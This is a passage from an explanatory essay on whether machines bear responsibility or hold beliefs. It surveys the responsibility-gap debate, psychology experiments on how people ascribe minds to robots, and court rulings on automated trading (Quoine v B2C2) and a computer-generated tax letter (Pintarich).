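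List thinks that in such cases we can sometimes hold the organisation itself responsible. A pharmacy can collect information about errors, consider whether its procedures are good enough and change them, so it may meet his three conditions. But he warns against concluding that somebody must be responsible just because it would be unsatisfactory if nobody were. If an unforeseeable movement of crowds in a town centre leads to a stampede, there may be no one to blame. Likewise, the sorter wouldn't be responsible just because every person at the pharmacy was blameless.

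Véliz also urges caution for a practical reason, which is that those who design and use algorithms may escape blame and become more reckless if people start to blame the algorithms. The pharmacy's managers, for example, would no doubt prefer a report of a mistake by the machine to a report that they had never tested it with the new codes.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn while in use create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold makers and operators responsible because they can predict and control what a machine does. If the machine keeps changing its own rules, they may lose that ability, and blaming them for the results seems unfair. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, similarly asks whether a program that changes itself could become so autonomous that its designers are no longer responsible for it.

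Johnson doesn't think learning makes such a difference. She imagines a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them, and learns the most efficient way to get into each kind. After a while, neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it works. Johnson says the two are simply taking a risk, and should be careful about what they release into the world. Her answer seems right for a program whose purpose is to infect other people's computers. It is less satisfactory for a carefully tested medical device that learns something harmful. Its makers took a risk, but the risk may have been reasonable, and the harm may be far greater than any fault of theirs.

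Matthias's responsibility gap doesn't arise for the pharmacy's fixed-rule sorter. Anybody who compared the rule with the list of codes could have predicted that a box marked 4178 would go into the wrong lane, and the engineer could have prevented this by adding a digit. If it is still hard to say who was at fault, that is because several people shared the work, as on the ferry. But harm from a very large program might be hard to foresee even if the program never learned anything.

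A trained sorter is an intermediate case. Suppose the pharmacy uses one that recognises boxes with a camera, and it confuses the diabetes drug with another drug in a similar box. Perhaps nobody can say what rule caused the error. But the engineers froze the classifier before they used it, so they could have tested it on the new box first, and the result would still have held a month later. If the sorter had kept learning from each day's corrections, it might have passed the test on Monday and sent out the wrong drug on Friday.

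## How people and courts describe what simple machines know and intend

If somebody says that the lift knows she is waiting, we understand her at once, but it is harder to find out whether she thinks it is true. Psychologists and philosophers have run experiments on how readily people talk this way, and judges have had to decide what a machine "knew" or "decided" when a lot of money depended on the answer.

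### From triangles to robots

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film in which two triangles and a disc moved around a rectangle with an opening like a door. They asked the students to write down what happened. One student described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms. The others described the shapes as living beings, usually people, who chased, fought and hid from one another.

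Nobody thinks the triangles wanted anything. If movement alone can prompt people to talk of goals, our talk of a thermostat's goals is weak evidence that it has any. *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds* lists several benefits of describing things this way, such as making sense of unfamiliar processes and remembering events better. People can get these benefits whether or not the descriptions are true, as Dennett's electrician did with lightning.

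People ascribe some kinds of mental state more readily than others. In 2007 Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner published an online survey in which people compared 13 characters, two at a time, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey asked about one of 18 mental capacities, and the researchers collected nearly 2,400 completed surveys. Based on the answers, the capacities fell into two groups, which the researchers called "experience" (including hunger, pain and joy) and "agency" (including planning, memory and self-control). People rated Kismet as having moderate agency but hardly any experience.

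Desire came out in the "experience" group, but the survey explained desire as longing or hoping for things. A thermostat's set point doesn't have to involve any longing, so the result is only weak evidence that people would credit a robot with thoughts but not goals, or that they would deny that a thermostat has a goal.

In *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, Sytsma and Machery (2009) used a simpler robot called Jimmy, much like our tidying robot. Jimmy has a video camera, wheels and two grippers. In one story, somebody tells him to put a red box in front of a door, and he picks it out from a blue one and a green one. In another, a box gives him an electric shock, and he lets go and moves away. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale whether Jimmy saw red or felt pain. Other participants read the same stories about an ordinary student.

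*The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind* explains that the experiment tested the common philosophical claim that it is obvious from our own experience that there is something it is like to see red or feel pain. If this is obvious to everyone, non-philosophers should treat the two states alike and deny both to a robot that they think has no experiences. In fact, they generally said that the robot, Jimmy, saw red but denied that he felt pain. Philosophers were more reluctant to say that he saw red. Sytsma and Machery suggested that most people connect experience with whether a state is pleasant or unpleasant, but in two later experiments by other researchers this made no difference to whether people said that a simple robot could smell things or feel emotions.

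*Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection* (Sytsma, 2018) discusses the most prominent objection, which is that "see" has two meanings. People may have meant only that Jimmy had detected the colour and could use this information. Sytsma and Machery replied that the answers should then have formed two clusters, one from people who took "see" in this sense and one from people who took it to involve experience, but they found no such clusters. This doesn't rule out the objection, because nearly everybody may have taken "see" in the informational sense when the story was about a robot.

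The experiment shows that people can credit a machine with something that sounds mental without first crediting it with feelings. If they use "see" literally, in the informational sense, for a machine that detects red and acts on it, they may use "believe" in a similar way. The experiment doesn't show that they do, since one can see a red box without forming any belief about it.

*Mental State Attribution to Robots* (Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke, 2022), the broadest survey of this research, reviews 155 studies. It found that people ascribe mental states least to computers, more to robots and most to human beings. What people ascribe to a robot also depends on its behaviour and appearance, and on their own age and motivation. The difference between robots and people can be small. In *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* (Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke,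 2017), 90 participants saw pictures and descriptions of eight behaviours, performed by either a person or a humanoid robot. They judged how intentional the behaviours were, and which explanations were plausible, in much the same way for both.

### Do people mean it literally?

Someone who strongly agrees on a questionnaire that a robot knows something may be describing the robot as she would describe a character in a story. Most people would agree that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street, and they might give the statement seven out of seven, without meaning that he existed.

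Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested whether people mean such statements literally. They recruited 614 people online in the United States and kept the answers of 513. Each participant read one of 12 versions of a story about Jarvis, who manages a company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, another company, or "a robot equipped with artificial intelligence, who can take his own decisions". The story said either that Jarvis knew about the pollution or that he didn't. It ended either with a dry season, in which many people fell ill, or with heavy rain that diluted the fertiliser and prevented any harm.

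Participants first rated how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and whether he knew about the pollution, wanted it and caused it intentionally. They then saw four statements on one screen: that Jarvis knew the groundwater would be polluted, that he "knew" it, that he had information about it, and that he was aware of it. Stuart and Kneer expected that people who considered a robot's knowledge metaphorical would prefer the version in quotation marks or the more cautious "had information".

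People generally ascribed knowledge to the robot as readily as to the human and the company, and they didn't prefer the cautious versions for the robot. They were much less willing to say that any of the three wanted to pollute the water, even when Jarvis knew what would happen.

This is some evidence that people ascribe knowledge to robots literally, but there are several reasons not to rely on it too much:

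- The story itself said "Jarvis knows this", so participants who agreed that he knew may just have been repeating what they had read.
- They didn't have to choose between the four statements. Somebody who thought that the robot had information, and that one could loosely call this knowledge, could agree with all of them.
- The quotation marks made little difference even when Jarvis was human. It is odd to say that a man who knows something only "knows" it, so participants may have ignored the punctuation.
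- Jarvis had a name and could make his own decisions. People might answer differently about a scale connected to an arm.

The answers about blame also suggest that people didn't treat the robot exactly like a person. Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution mattered far more than whether Jarvis was a robot, an employee or a company. But when people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. They also blamed a robot that knowingly caused illness less than one that took the same risk but caused no illness because it rained. Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that after real harm people look for a responsible human, perhaps to avoid a responsibility gap. If so, participants who said that the robot knew what it was doing may still have thought that somebody else should be held responsible.

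*Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition* describes a brain-imaging study in which people interacted with a human, a robot and a computer program. Brain areas that we use to think about other people's minds became active only with the human partner. This suggests that we don't think about machines quite as we think about people, even if we use the same words for both. But it doesn't show that the words are metaphorical when applied to machines, since we might work out what a simple machine believes in a different way and still be right.

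The most direct method is to ask people whether they think a robot's mental states really exist. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, points out that few studies of how people interact with robots have set out to do this. One reason may be the influence of Dennett, who on one reading thought that our predictions don't depend on whether the beliefs we ascribe really exist. If two depot workers both say that the sorter thinks the parcel is heavy, they will both expect it to go to lane B, even if only one of them means it literally. So we can't tell which one does by watching them work.

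### What did the trading program know?

On 19 April 2017 a computer program in Singapore sold cryptocurrency for about 250 times its market price. Quoine, which ran the exchange, had changed some passwords six days earlier but had forgotten to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. That program placed most of the offers on Quoine's exchange, so offers gradually ran out. The exchange's software then flagged two customers who had borrowed ether as at risk of not repaying it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

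The cheapest offers left came from a company called B2C2. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had written its trading program to use an emergency price of 10 bitcoin for 1 ether when it had too little market data to calculate a price. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, normally worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

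In Singapore, a contract is void if one side made a mistake about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. If the other side didn't know but should have, a court may still set the contract aside if that side also behaved unconscionably. No human knew about these trades until after they had happened, so the judges had to ask what B2C2 knew when only its program had been involved.

In 2019, a judge at the Singapore International Commercial Court said of trading programs, "They have no mind of their own." He compared them to a kitchen blender. To learn the intention behind what a blender does, we ask the cook who filled it and switched it on. But the person who switches on a trading program may have no idea what it will do, so the judge thought we should ask the programmer instead.

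Four of the five judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) agreed. They added that a programmer's later knowledge also counts, up to the moment of the contract, because otherwise somebody could discover that a program was exploiting a mistake and let it continue. They asked whether Boonen, when he chose the emergency price, knew or ought to have known that only somebody who had made a mistake would accept it, and whether he had meant to take advantage of this. They found that he hadn't, and that he had mainly wanted to keep the program running and protect his company in unusual conditions. They also held that the two customers' mistake was about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. Quoine had therefore broken its contract with B2C2 by cancelling the trades.

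The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, thought it was unrealistic to look for the relevant knowledge in the programmer's past, because Boonen could hardly have foreseen this particular breakdown. Mance proposed asking what a reasonable trader would have thought if he had known at the time what was happening. The answer was easy to find in an email B2C2 sent Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have let Quoine reverse the trades. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and didn't think people who use them agree to be bound by whatever they do. The majority replied that both sides had chosen to trade without a human check, so it was artificial to imagine one.

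None of the judges thought that the program knew about the mistake. This doesn't commit them to Searle's view that such machines have no beliefs at all. McCarthy might have said that B2C2's program believed there were too few offers on the exchange, since this would explain why it used the emergency price. But nothing in the program represented the other traders or what they had in mind, so even on a generous theory it had no belief about their mistake. The trial judge went further and said that such programs don't know what external events cause them to act. McCarthy would have disagreed, but the case didn't depend on this point.

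The judgments apply to *deterministic* programs, which the Singapore Court of Appeal defined as always giving the same output for the same input. The court also described them as doing just what the programmer told them to do. For the fixed-rule sorter, the two descriptions are equivalent. If the depot overcharged a customer because the scale read 2 kg too high, a court could ask what the engineer knew about the scale.

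But the trained sorter fits only the first description of a deterministic system. Now that its engineers have frozen its numbers, it will always give the same output for the same image, but nobody wrote the rule it follows. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* says that a programmer's decision lies behind every step of a deterministic program, and contrasts such programs with trained systems whose output may vary. The trained sorter fits neither category. If it confused two kinds of parcel, a court could ask what its engineers had learned from testing it, but not why they had written the rule that caused the error.

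The trial judge left open what to say about artificial intelligence that might have a mind of its own. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, later avoided the question in the model law on automated contracts it adopted in 2024. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an automated system's action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out.

### A letter without a decision

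In 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. The officer handling the request typed some information into a computer system, which produced a letter from a template and sent it without the officer reading it. The letter offered to accept A$839,115.43 and said this included interest. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later told him the letter had been a mistake and he still owed most of the interest.

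In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia had to determine whether anybody had decided to cancel the interest on Pintarich's tax debt. Two of the three judges agreed with Pintarich that the tax office's letter naturally read as saying that the payment would settle everything. But they held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The officer had decided to give Pintarich more time to pay, but neither he nor anybody else had reached a conclusion about cancelling the interest, so Pintarich lost.

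The third judge, Duncan Kerr, disagreed. He thought courts should ask whether the office was following its normal practices and whether the world at large would take the result to be a decision. The officer had the authority to cancel the interest and had meant to send a letter. Kerr thought the office could not disown the letter, just as it could not have done so if the officer had dictated one, received a faulty copy and signed it without checking. He also warned that the expectation of a human mental process may be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", because government departments already use automated systems to make decisions in bulk.

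The majority found that the officer had not gone through the mental process a decision requires. Nobody argued that the template system had considered Pintarich's request, so the case is not a ruling that computers can't make decisions. Still, the majority's definition creates a problem for letters that no officer is involved in. Parliament can solve it by legislation, and Kerr mentioned an Australian law on business names under which a computer program's decision can be treated as the agency's own.

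The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 (The Tax Institute, 2018). Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, asks whether traditional legal doctrines still suit automated processes, and *Deliberation and automation* calls for a more flexible, modern interpretation of "decision". Lawyers can support this without changing their minds about machines, because if courts called any official output a decision, they could say that a program had decided to send a letter without implying that it had thought about anything.

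### What usage can settle

Judges have to determine who should bear a loss or whether an official letter is binding, and they can define "know" and "decide" for that purpose. The Singapore trial court quoted a British judge who compared finding the "governing mind" of a company with finding that of a factory staffed by robots. Judges also treat a company as knowing what certain of its employees know, but we wouldn't conclude from this that the company has a mind of its own in addition to theirs. Similarly, the ruling that B2C2 knew only what Boonen knew doesn't show that B2C2's program had no beliefs.

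Ordinary usage is more relevant to the philosophical question, because "belief" is an ordinary word. Searle thinks it is a plain fact that thermostats don't have beliefs. If most people said that they do, and still said so after learning how a thermostat works, he could hardly appeal to what everybody knows. A philosopher who insisted that belief requires consciousness would also have to admit to proposing a stricter use of the word, and give a reason for it. The experiments described here don't show that people talk about thermostats this way, because their questions were about more impressive machines and they didn't test whether people would change their minds after learning how the machines worked.

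Even if everyone described a thermostat as having beliefs, that wouldn't settle whether its reading does what a belief does. People once called whales fish and were wrong about what whales have in common with cod. Stuart and Kneer similarly accept that people's willingness to blame a machine doesn't show that it deserves blame. If everybody at the depot said that the sorter believed a parcel was heavy, we would know what they meant and what they expected the sorter to do, but we would still have to examine the machine to find out whether it could use the parcel's weight for anything except moving its arm.
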